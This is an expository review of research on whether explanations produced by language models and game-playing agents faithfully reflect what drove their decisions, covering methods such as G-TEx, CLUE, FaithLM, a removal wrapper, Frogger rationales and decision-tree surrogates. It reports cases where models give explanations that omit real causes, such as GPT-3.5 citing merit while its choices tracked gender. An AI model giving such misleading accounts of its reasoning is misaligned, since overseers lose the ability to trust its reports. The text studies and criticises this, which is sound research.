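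Dhaini and colleagues studied how explanations in the worked examples affect the accuracy of the answers. They used four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had got wrong when prompted without examples. The explanations came from people, from the tested model itself, or from another language model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). Because the tested model had originally answered these examples wrongly, the researchers asked it to explain the correct answer, so its explanations don't describe its real decisions.

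The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models. The "Step by step" prompt has no examples but includes an instruction to reason before answering.

| Task | Step by step | Examples without explanations | Own | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
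| Spotting sarcasm | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School mathematics | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on classification tasks, especially explanations written by another language model. This is true of sarcasm and Boolean expressions. But on the two tasks with human explanations, the best kind of explanation raised accuracy by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs, and o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy on sentence pairs by almost 12 points. Part of the large gains may also come from making the model write out its reasoning, rather than from the worked explanations. The prompts with explanations asked the model to write its own explanation too, and on sarcasm,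 asking it to reason step by step was enough to beat plain examples by more than 16 points.

The content of the explanations does matter, however. Shuffling GPT-4o-mini's explanations among examples from the same dataset lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on average, and by 16.2 points on sentence pairs. Using explanations from an unrelated dataset lowered it by 7.5 points on average. The models still performed reasonably well with these mismatched explanations, so a builder might not notice an error in the examples from the output alone.

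Dhaini and colleagues used two automatic faithfulness scores to select the model's most faithful explanations as examples. Average accuracy rose by only about one point with either score, and the two scores gave opposite results for roughly half of the explanations. The study measured only whether the examples improve the model's answers, and a builder cannot assume that better answers come with more faithful explanations.

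### Feeding highlights into the generator

Prompting a generator or training it on human-written text doesn't ensure that its explanations mention what drove the decision. One way to supply that information is to identify which parts of the input mattered to the prediction and pass them to the generator. G-TEx, which Sun attributes to Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), does this with highlight explanations.

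The highlights can be single words, pairs of words, or pairs of longer passages. In Sun's example, a claim places the Rodney King riots in "the most populous county in the USA", and the evidence mentions the riots and "Los Angeles County". Linking these two phrases shows which comparison mattered, while highlighting "USA" and "California" separately would leave out how the two texts are connected. G-TEx represents the highlights as a graph and adds a graph neural network layer, which passes information along the graph's links. The researchers then fine-tune the model to write explanations using this layer.

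According to Sun, the resulting explanations are more faithful in a test that inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions any that changed the answer. Human raters generally found them less redundant and better overall. But G-TEx cannot correct a misleading highlight, and the fine-tuned generator may still write something the highlight doesn't support. Sun also found that highlights that do well on faithfulness tests are not necessarily good indicators of whether a model used the text it was given. G-TEx requires a model that the builder can modify and retrain, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

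In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) also use importance scores, but put them directly into the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words influence the next one. They report significantly more faithful explanations across several models and benchmarks.

### Explaining why a classifier is unsure

A fact-checking system should give a different explanation when it is 55 percent sure of a claim than when it is 99 percent sure. From a number or a "probably", readers can learn that the system is uncertain but not why. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2026) presents CLUE, a method for producing explanations that name the conflicts and agreements in the evidence that account for the uncertainty.

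CLUE first finds pairs of passages that agree or conflict, taken either from the claim and a piece of evidence or from two pieces of evidence. This step needs no human-labelled examples of conflict. CLUE then uses these pairs to steer the language model as it writes, so that the explanation covers how they affect the model's confidence. Unlike G-TEx, CLUE does not retrain the model.

To test whether such an explanation is faithful, the researchers measured how much new evidence changed the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of verdict i. Entropy is zero when one verdict has probability 1 and highest when all verdicts are equally likely. Looking only for changed labels would miss cases where new evidence greatly lowers the model's confidence without changing its verdict.

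In tests with three language models and two fact-checking datasets, CLUE's explanations tracked the models' uncertainty more faithfully than explanations from a prompt that did not point to particular passages. They also agreed better with the models' verdicts, and human raters found them more helpful and informative, less redundant and more consistent with the input. Like G-TEx, CLUE needs access to the model's internals. It also assumes that the uncertainty comes from the evidence. If a model is unsure because it doesn't understand a technical term, for example, an explanation about conflicting passages could be misleading.

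### Rewarding explanations that favour the prediction

Sometimes the text of an explanation is enough to show that something is wrong. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 cites a hotel review's positive language to explain both why the review is genuine and why it is fake. A reason that supports both labels equally cannot explain why a classifier chose one of them.

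Zhao and Daumé measure this with the weight of evidence, a statistic that *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) had already applied to explaining predictions. The weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h is log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)], which is positive if the evidence is more likely when h is true. Here the evidence is the explanation, and the hypothesis is the predicted label. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity is the change in the log odds of the label once the model has read the explanation:

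C = log (p₁ / r₁) − log (p₀ / r₀)

Here p₀ and r₀ are the model's probabilities for the predicted label and the other label, given only the review. p₁ and r₁ are the same probabilities given both the review and the explanation. Zhao and Daumé use this version because a model's probability for a whole explanation is less reliable than its probability for a label, and also depends on the explanation's length.

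Researchers fine-tuned three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B) to detect fake hotel and product reviews, then had them explain their predictions. They counted an explanation as inconsistent if its score was below zero. By this standard, 61.7 percent of Yi-1.5's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4 percent of Llama-2's and 85.6 percent of Mistral's.

A negative score means that the model became less sure of its label after reading the explanation, not that the explanation supports the opposite label. If the model's confidence falls from 99 to 95 percent, the score is about −1.65 (with natural logarithms), although the model still strongly favours the label. Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned the models to classify reviews with no explanation attached, so any added text might lower their confidence. Scoring irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the drop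 comes simply from adding text. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Rank correlations between scores from different prompt formats were moderate to strong, with the weakest between 0.21 and 0.33.

Zhao and Daumé used direct preference optimisation to get more consistent explanations. This method trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. For each review in the training data, they sampled 80 explanations and paired some of the highest-scoring explanations with some of the lowest-scoring. On hotel reviews, the average score rose from −5.6 to −0.5 for Mistral, from −3.9 to 2.7 for Llama-2 and from 1.3 to 5.1 for Yi-1.5. The gains on product reviews were smaller, and only Yi-1.5's average ended above zero, at 0.1.

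Zhao and Daumé summarise these gains as improvements of 43.1 to 292.3 percent, but percentages are a poor way to describe changes in a score that can be negative. The 292.3 percent is Yi-1.5's rise of 3.8 points from a starting value close to zero. Llama-2's larger rise of 6.6 points is only about 169 percent.

A test that does not use the consistency score provides better evidence. Zhao and Daumé trained student models to imitate each classifier from 10 or 20 of its predictions and explanations. The students' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with the preference-trained explanations than with the original ones. This suggests that the training did more than raise the consistency score. Still, Zhao and Daumé describe consistency only as a necessary condition for faithfulness, and a persuasive invented reason would pass a consistency check. The method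 also needs access to the model's probabilities, and they tested it only on tasks with two labels.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) applies the same kind of training to a different score, which compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ECQA, the average score rose by 13 percent when LIME, a common method, estimated word importance, but by only 2.7 percent with another method. The gains were also smaller when the original model made the decisions and the trained model explained them. A builder who wants to explain a classifier already in use would need this arrangement, because preference training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations.

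### Contradicting the explanation

If a model relied on a fact, telling it the opposite should change its answer. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a contrary-hint score and searches for explanations that score highly, without needing access to the model's weights.

An early version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A second language model writes the contrary statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and puts it in front of the question. The first model now answers yes, so the explanation gets a high score. The score is f(X) − f(X | ¬E), where f(X) is the model's output for question X and ¬E is the contrary of explanation E.

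If the answer doesn't change, the explainer receives its earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one meant to score higher. The loop ends when the answer flips or after 20 rounds. A similar loop improves the prompt that asks for explanations. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, on commonsense questions, reading comprehension and questions about cause and effect. The refined explanations flipped the answers more often than explanations from simple prompting or chain-of-thought. They were also closer in content to the human explanations in ECQA, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful.

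Chuang and colleagues support the score with a theoretical analysis, but they define faithfulness as a shift in the prediction when something contradicts the explanation, which is close to what the score measures. A flipped answer may only show that the model follows its prompt. A model that had memorised the answer about magnets, without using a rule about poles, might still change its answer when the prompt states a false rule. The search worsens this problem by rewarding any statement whose opposite is persuasive. An explanation that merely restated the answer would score very well, because contradicting it amounts to instructing the model to give a different answer. A builder who uses the loop should therefore judge the final explanations by some other test.

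### Changing the decision to fit the explanation

Unlike these methods, which try to improve the explanation, the approach in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) changes the decision and keeps the explanation method the same. It starts from cases where an explanation omits something that influenced the answer. In one case from earlier research, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 percent. None of the explanations gave gender as a reason.

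Luo and colleagues' method, the removal wrapper, first asks the model for an answer and an explanation. A second language model lists the pieces of information in the question, checks which ones the explanation cites as reasons for the answer, and rewrites the question without the rest. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh session, and the user receives only this new answer and its explanation. In the nursing example, the second model would remove gender from the question because the explanation didn't cite it as a reason.

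The researchers tested the wrapper with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint at a randomly chosen answer. They focused on questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, 100 for Qwen and 86 for Gemma. For each piece of information, they compared its effect on the answer with how often the explanations credited it. With the wrapper, the correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Much of this increase follows from the design, since a deleted hint can't affect the answer or appear in the explanation. The wrapper's explanations also made it easier for another model to predict answers to related questions, whereas the original explanations made it harder. This result depends less on the design, but with so few questions, the confidence intervals for the wrapper's gain reached zero.

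The wrapper guarantees a complete explanation only if the second model finds and removes everything the explanation leaves out, and if the new explanation cites the same information as the old one. It does not correct explanations that cite factors with no influence on the answer. It can also delete relevant information that an explanation left out only for brevity. The wrapper also hides the original bias from auditors. A builder can avoid this by logging both answers and examining the cases where they differ, although some differences will be due to chance if the model samples its answers.

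## Training an agent's explainer on players' spoken reasons

An agent's moves need explaining as much as a classifier's labels do, but researchers had no ready-made corpus of explanations for moves. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) made a small one by asking people to play Frogger and talk about their moves. They then trained a network to produce similar sentences for a program's moves. They called this AI rationalization, or explaining a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior."

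People don't always know why they acted, and when asked, they may come up with a plausible reason on the spot. Listeners accept such reasons and feel they have learned something about the speaker. Ehsan and colleagues wanted agents to offer the same kind of reason, which should still give some insight into what they are doing.

### The first version

Twelve players talked while they played, sent their recordings to an online transcription service and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that picks a sentence based on the move and the board before and after it. The grammar could supply a sentence for every possible move on a map. The researchers also knew which rule had produced each sentence, so they could score the network automatically.

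The network was an encoder-decoder, like the label-first model for e-SNLI, but its input was a string of symbols for the two boards and the move. The researchers held back a fifth of the examples for testing. They used BLEU to match each generated sentence to the closest one the grammar could produce, and counted it as correct if both came from the same rule. The network scored 77.7, 68.7 and 80 percent on three maps with different numbers of obstacles, while always choosing the most common rule scored 17 to 20 percent.

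These figures measure how well the network learned the researchers' rules for what a player would say. The examples covered every possible move, whether or not a trained agent would make it, so the scores would have been the same for any policy.

In a second experiment, 53 people imagined that they were trapped under a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots take the same route through a redesigned Frogger. One robot gave rationalizations, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical values. When ranking the robots by satisfaction, participants put the rationalizing robot first most often and the numerical robot last most often. One participant wrote that the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Because the routes were the same, any sense of knowing one robot better than another came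 from the text alone.

### Recording a reason for every move

For the 2019 version, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained the explainer on what players said. After each move, the game paused for 10 seconds and turned on the microphone so the player could explain the move. Speech recognition software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. Players who repeated a move for the same reason could press a "redo" button to copy their previous explanation. After the game, they stepped through a replay and could edit all their explanations again. Sixty people, who spent about 36 minutes each on the task, supplied over 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations, which the researchers used without further cleaning.

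The pause ties each explanation to one board and one move, but it also means that players gave their reasons after moving, so even the human explanations may not describe what drove the move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a game with natural breaks. Later projects recorded people who talked as they played. The annotators for *Game-TARS* (2025) voiced their thoughts at three or more key moments per minute, and software used timestamps to match their speech with the screen, keyboard and mouse. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), players had to work out each game's goal themselves while talking continuously, and were told to put detailed commentary ahead of speed.

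The 2019 generator is also an encoder-decoder. Its input lists what is on each square of the board, followed by the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left. Ehsan and colleagues built two versions:

- The focused-view generator receives only a 7-by-7 window around the frog. A tabular Q-learning agent had learned to play well with a view of this size.
- The complete-view generator receives the whole board. During training, each square had a 20 percent chance of being replaced with a dummy value, which discourages the network from relying on accidental patterns.

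For a move up, the focused-view rationale was that the path ahead was clear, while the complete-view rationale mentioned a truck the frog had to avoid. For a move down, the focused-view rationale was "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete-view rationale was that "the middle log was not going to come in time", followed by a remark about lining up three "laws". The network seems to have learned that word from a speech recogniser's mistake, since the player presumably said "logs".

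### How people rated the rationales

In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five videos, each showing one move with three rationales. One rationale came from the generator and one was picked at random from the corpus. The third was the one that three researchers had unanimously chosen from the corpus as the best for that move. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and half saw complete-view ones. They rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale:

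- The rationale made them confident in the character's ability to perform its task.
- It looked as if a human had made it.
- It adequately justified the action.
- It helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both versions of the generator scored significantly higher than the random rationales on all four statements, and significantly lower than the best human ones. The random rationales were easy to beat because they usually described a different situation, and Ehsan and colleagues use them only to show that their generator doesn't write nonsense. Complete-view rationales scored closer to the human ones because people rated the human rationales lower when they saw them next to complete-view text. The ratings therefore depend on what else is on the screen and aren't comparable with ratings from another study.

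Participants also explained their ratings. One participant had very little confidence in the random and focused-view rationales because they mentioned absent objects or got the order of events wrong. Viewers can catch such hallucinations by looking at the board. Participants judged human-likeness less consistently. Some thought spelling errors pointed to a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors.

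In the second study, 65 other people compared the two styles. The complete view gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent's ability to do its task, while 15 chose the focused view. The margins were similar when they imagined a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Participants liked signs of planning ahead. One thought that knowing the agent's plans would help to "catch mistakes earlier". Another expected to find the faulty step in the robot's reasoning and fix it.

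### What the ratings cannot show

Both participants treated the rationales as a true account of how the agent decides, but neither study tested whether they were. The moves in the videos came from human players. The researchers fed these moves to the generator and presented its output as an agent's reasons, so the ratings involved no trained policy. The ratings also cover only five moves, which is very few for judging a generator that must handle any position on the board.

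People had more confidence in the complete view than in the focused view by about three to one, but the complete view can give reasons the agent could not have had. If an agent sees only a 7-by-7 window, a log on the far side of the board cannot be its reason for moving. Looking back on the project in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering". They expected the complete view to use information that the algorithm does not consider. The focused view avoids this mistake, but "accurately reflects" is still too strong, because a generator with the same window as the agent can mention a car that made no difference to the agent's choice.

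A simple test would be to remove the car that a rationale mentions and see whether the trained Q-learning agent still makes the same move. Another would be to change only squares outside the agent's window, which can't affect its move. Any change in the stated reason would then show that the rationale depends on information the agent doesn't use.

High ratings don't show that people understand an agent better, either. Pradyumna Tambwekar, who had worked on the 2019 Frogger study, tested this with Gombolay in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023). They gave each of 231 people a description of a simulated self-driving car's policy as a decision tree, a program or one of two prose texts, all derived from the same tree. Participants rated the more readable prose text as more useful than the tree, but they predicted the car's actions better with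 the tree. Prose did relatively better among people with little experience of computer science.

Rationales also have less of an advantage over plainer text than the 2017 ranking suggested. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) repeated the three-robot comparison with 96 students of AI and 83 people with no AI background, this time using a route found by a trained Q-learning agent. The students preferred the rationale robot on all five measures. Rationales are meant mainly for people without technical knowledge, but the group with no AI background had no significant preference between the rationale robot and the robot that announced its moves on confidence, understandability or willingness to give the robot a second chance, though they found the rationale robot friendlier.

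The third robot in this study displayed its Q-values, the estimates of future reward that determined its moves. This was the most faithful of the three displays, but participants didn't know what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action. Even so, the students ranked this robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use this case to warn that explanations offered in good faith can create unwarranted trust.

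### Rationales as communication

Ehsan and colleagues see a rationale as a means of communication that gives a non-expert an immediate reason in familiar terms. They do not present rationales as faithful, and they recommend adding other kinds of explanation where people need technical accuracy. By 2019 they had stopped using the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses.

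This is a reasonable aim for a companion in a game, where rapport matters most. It fits less well with another of the paper's purposes, helping an operator understand a failure and decide how to respond. Suppose an agent moves up into traffic because its Q-table contains a bad estimate, but the generated rationale is that the path was clear. The operator would look for the fault in the wrong place, as with the self-driving car that misclassifies a cyclist.

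The comparison with people is also weaker than it seems. A reason that a person makes up can still be informative, because speaker and listener have similar goals and habits, and because people often try to act consistently with the reasons they have given. The Frogger generator has no such connection to the agent, because it receives only the situation and the move. This may do little harm while the agent plays well, since any good player has to avoid cars, and a good reason for a good move will often be close to whatever made the agent choose it. When the agent plays badly, a generator trained on players' reasons for their own moves would probably still give a sensible-sounding reason, which could be very different from what made the agent choose the move.

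In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues proposed adding more and more errors to the rationalizations to see when people's confidence would fall. That experiment would be valuable because confidence that stays high despite many errors offers users no protection. Ehsan and Riedl later questioned whether explanations should always encourage people to accept a system's output, and suggested that some should invite reasonable scepticism. At a minimum, a builder who uses rationales should label them as reasons a player might give for the move.

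### Explaining from what the agent acts on

Another approach makes the explanation part of the decision. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), one network generates a thought from the agent's task and observations, and a second network uses that thought to choose an action. *Game-TARS* similarly uses its players' spoken thoughts to train an agent that generates thoughts before acting. Both are explain-then-predict designs and have the usual weakness that the agent could act without using the explanation. The action network in *Thought Cloning*, for example, also receives the observations and could rely on those alone.

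*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) draws its explanations from the agent's own record of the world. The agent, HEX-RL, plays text adventures such as *Zork*, where the player reads descriptions and types commands. At each step, a question-answering model answers questions about the game's text, such as "What am I carrying?" The answers go into a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩, such as ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩. The graph's four parts cover the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as locations.

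The agent chooses its command from a vector v, which in simplified form is

v = g + Σ αᵢoᵢ + Σ βⱼsⱼ

Here g represents the whole graph, the oᵢ represent the game's text and the agent's last command, and the sⱼ represent the four parts of the graph. The agent learns the attention weights α and β while it trains to maximise its reward. To explain a command, the system finds the entities with the largest weights β in the four parts and puts the facts about them into sentence templates. For example, when the agent takes the egg, the explanation is "egg is interactable".

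Every fact in a HEX-RL explanation is in the graph that the agent used, and the fact's weight was part of the calculation. The explanation therefore justifies a stronger claim than a Frogger rationale does, since a complete-view rationale can cite a log that the agent never saw. If the question-answering model has misread the game, the explanation may contain an error, but that error was also in the agent's input.

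Peng and colleagues describe these as the facts that most influenced the action, but this doesn't follow from the design. The explanation uses only the last term of the formula, so information in g or in the game's text could determine the command without appearing in the explanation. A large attention weight also doesn't prove that the agent would have acted differently without the fact. The researchers did not delete the cited facts to check whether the command changed.

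Such a test would also help with explanations that seem wrong. When the agent went west in a game called *Library*, its explanation was "I am in the Rare Books now." Peng and colleagues count this as a failure because it doesn't justify the command. It may still be accurate, since an agent that has memorised a route can choose its next move based only on which room it is in.

Peng and colleagues had 40 people compare these explanations with phrases selected from the game's text by attention. Participants preferred the graph-based explanations on confidence, human-likeness and understandability. These are nearly the same measures as in the Frogger work, and they give equally little evidence of faithfulness. The design only slightly reduces average performance. Over nine games, HEX-RL averaged 28.2 percent of the maximum score in its final 100 episodes, compared with 30.8 percent for the best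 of four other agents, and its highest scores were slightly better than theirs.

A few facts about the current room can't explain an action that becomes useful only much later, such as picking up a lamp that the player will need in a dark place. For these cases, HEX-RL searches 300 games recorded after training for steps that regularly occur together. If every game in which the agent opens the egg also includes taking it, HEX-RL gives opening the egg as the reason for taking it. A language model trained on transcripts of human play then keeps the steps a person would probably take, and a final filter keeps those that share an object or a place or that matter for the score. Participants found that these longer explanations made it easier to see how the actions served the goal. However, the pattern shows only that the egg has to be taken before it can be opened, and the agent may have taken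 it for some other reason. The language-model filter also reintroduces rationalization, because it selects steps that would make sense for a human player.

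## Explaining an agent from its recorded behaviour

HEX-RL can cite facts the agent used because its designers built the agent around a store of facts. Most agents have no such store, but anyone who can run an agent can record which action it takes in which state, and an explainer can work from those records. The explanation then depends on what that agent does, whereas the Frogger rationales came from what human players said.

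Early systems of this kind put their findings into fixed sentence templates, as Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah did in 2017 for robot controllers. A template adds nothing false to the facts put into it, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues consider such methods too limited in what they can express. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), they use a language model instead, and try to keep it from inventing reasons by giving it part of a simplified copy of the agent's policy.

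### Copying the policy into a decision tree

The copy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. It serves as a surrogate model, simple enough to read and trained to choose the same actions as the agent. Out of a set Π of allowed trees, the builder wants the one with the lowest expected loss:

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[L(s, a, π)]

Here s is a state, a is the agent's action in that state, and the loss L penalises a tree that would choose a different action.

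A tree trained only on recorded games will sooner or later make a mistake and reach a state the agent would never have reached. It has no example to copy there, so it makes more mistakes. The DAgger algorithm deals with this by letting the tree act, recording the states it reaches, adding the action the agent would choose in each, and training the tree again on the larger set. The method doesn't need access to the agent's internals, but the builder must be able to find out what the agent would do in new states, which old logs don't show.

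To explain a move, the system follows the tree from the first question down to the action and writes out each answer as a short statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". This list, called the decision path, includes only what the tree checked, so it is shorter than a full description of the state and gives some indication of what the policy depends on.

The path and the action then go into a prompt for a language model. The prompt also includes a description of the environment, an explanation of what the path means, three sample explanations by a human expert, and a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally. In one sample, the path has 32 statements, most of them about rooms without rubble or rooms the engineer is not in. The expert picks one, that there is rubble two rooms to the east, as the likely reason for a move east. The language model has to make the same kind of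 selection, so it can make mistakes even when the tree is perfect.

### A move that fits two strategies

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms. An engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic can rescue the victims. Under the "search" strategy, the two explore every room before doing anything else. Under "rescue", they deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Under a third strategy, they ignore both and follow a fixed route. The researchers wrote these policies by hand, so they knew the true goal behind every move. But hand-written rules are probably easier to copy into a tree than a neural network's policy.

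In one state, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east. An engineer would make this move whether searching or rescuing, and only the next move would differ. But the decision paths already differ in this state, because the searching engineer's path consists mostly of checks on whether rooms have been explored, while the rescuing engineer's consists of checks for rubble. A reader of the searching engineer's path can infer that the engineer is ignoring rubble for now.

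The researchers compared explanations that GPT-4 wrote from three inputs: the path, raw records (a sample of the agent's earlier states and actions), and the current state and action alone. A human expert graded 20 explanations of each kind for each type of search-and-rescue state. GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next move from its own explanation. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Situation | Strategy: path | Strategy: raw records | Strategy: neither | Next move: path | Next move: raw records | Next move: neither |
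|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous move, agent is rescuing | 90 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Ambiguous move, agent is searching | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Agent is rescuing and about to reach its goal | 100 | 75 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Agent follows a fixed route | 80 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 65 | 35 |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a disaster area would be rescuing. It scored respectably when this was true and zero when the agent was searching. Such an explainer could do well in a test on agents that behave as expected and fail on any agent with unexpected priorities.

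The raw records came from the same policy and should have contained evidence against the assumption. But GPT-4 received them as rows of ones and zeros, to save space, while the path was in plain English, so some of the path's advantage may come from the format. Explanations based on the path were also less accurate about the exact room the agent was heading for. For ambiguous moves by a searching agent, only 35 percent identified the room correctly.

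The two lower rows show a weakness of using a single path, which covers only the questions that led to the current move. When that move completes a goal, the path contains little about what comes next. On the fixed route, GPT-4 predicted more moves correctly from the raw records because it noticed that the agent kept going north and south. It almost never worked out why, which shows that correct predictions don't prove that an explanation is correct.

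### Predicting the next move with and without an explanation

Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with 29 people, mostly university students. In this form of simulatability test, participants watched the agent move, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the path, the raw records, a template that listed the path, or a human expert.

According to the main text of the paper, the odds of a correct prediction (right answers divided by wrong ones) with path explanations were about 4 times the odds with no explanation, 14 times the odds with raw-record explanations and 18 times the odds with the template. If people were right half the time with no explanation, they would be right 80 percent of the time with path explanations.

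The paper's appendix assigns the same three figures differently, giving 14 for no explanation, 18 for raw records and 4 for the template. Path explanations have the best result in both versions. Both also suggest that people did worse with raw-record explanations than with none. The template appears harmful in the first set of figures but helpful in the appendix.

Raw-record explanations may have done harm partly because participants were told to base their second prediction on the explanation, rather than on their own judgement, even if they distrusted it. Results for path explanations and the expert's explanations did not differ significantly, but the two gave different results in only 16 cases, too few to show that they are equally good.

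When people compared explanations side by side, they clearly preferred path explanations to the template, and the expert's explanations to path explanations. They had no significant preference between path and raw-record explanations, although they had predicted far less accurately with the raw-record ones. Ratings alone would therefore have given a builder no reason to use the tree. In interviews, some people said they had noticed that a raw-record explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent.

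Participants also marked statements they thought were false or illogical. In one example from their tutorial, the explanation said the medic was going west to rescue a victim, but the medic then walked past the victim without stopping. Path explanations contained far fewer hallucinations than the other generated explanations, but people's marks had no significant relationship to where the hallucinations were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of marking an explanation that contained a hallucination runs from about a quarter to about ten times the odds for one that did not. It is safer to conclude that the study gives no evidence that readers will catch errors, which is reason enough to prevent them earlier.

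### When the tree is wrong

A tree rarely copies a policy perfectly. In the search-and-rescue task, the trees chose the same action as the original policy 83 to 96 percent of the time for the search and rescue strategies, and always for the fixed route. They matched the policy 78 percent of the time in Pacman and 75 percent in BabyAI, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a particular object.

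Zhang and colleagues' system explains a move only if the tree and the agent choose the same action. This prevents the worst errors, such as giving reasons for going left when the agent went right. But at these rates it would leave roughly a quarter of the moves in Pacman and BabyAI unexplained. Those may well be the moves people most want explained, since an agent's oddest decisions are hard to reproduce with a simple tree.

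The check also misses trees that choose the right action for the wrong reason. Suppose the tree for a searching engineer had mistakenly learned to base its choice on rubble. In room (1, 0) it would still choose to go east, the check would pass, and the language model would turn a misleading path into a clear but misleading explanation. Such errors are likely when two features usually occur together, because the tree can use either one and fit the records equally well.

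Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent the agent's decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and compare their explanations to the ideas people form about why a pet or another person does something. This standard is fair for someone who works next to a robot and needs to know where it will go next, but too low for a builder looking for a fault, which may be in the part of the policy that the tree got wrong. As with the car in a Frogger rationale, the builder should test the cited feature on the original agent, not on the tree. The method also needs inputs that a tree can split on, such as whether a room contains rubble, so it does not work directly on camera images.

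### Summarising a whole policy

Someone deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know its habits, which explanations of single moves convey slowly. The older way to show them is to select video clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that picks the moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

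where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of future reward for action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all actions. A later step avoids filling the video with near-identical scenes. People judged agents' capabilities better from these clips than from simpler selections, but they still had to work out the pattern for themselves.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to describe patterns in an agent's behaviour. Their system, *SySLLM*, first converts the agent's experience into a text log. At each step, a rule-based program describes what the agent can see (such as "facing a locked door with a key to the left"), names the action, and records the reward so far. In most of the tests, the log covered 50 episodes of a small grid-world task, such as finding a key and opening a door within 70 steps. The system then prompts the language model to report recurring behaviour, ways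 of handling obstacles, inconsistencies, and figures such as the average number of steps.

The expanded version of the work, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), handles logs too long for the model by splitting them into parts, summarising each part and then summarising the summaries. Because the model's output varies from run to run, both versions generate several candidates, convert each into a vector that represents its meaning, and choose the one at the median distance from the average vector. Candidates near the average tend to be general, while those far from it contain details that may apply only to a few episodes.

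To check the generated summaries, Admoni and colleagues had graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch two minutes of video per agent and write their own. They split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half credit for partial matches. On average, the generated summaries covered 84 percent of the students' claims (recall), and the students endorsed 84 percent of the generated claims (precision). All the students rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which an observer can't confirm by seeing the agent turn at a wall.

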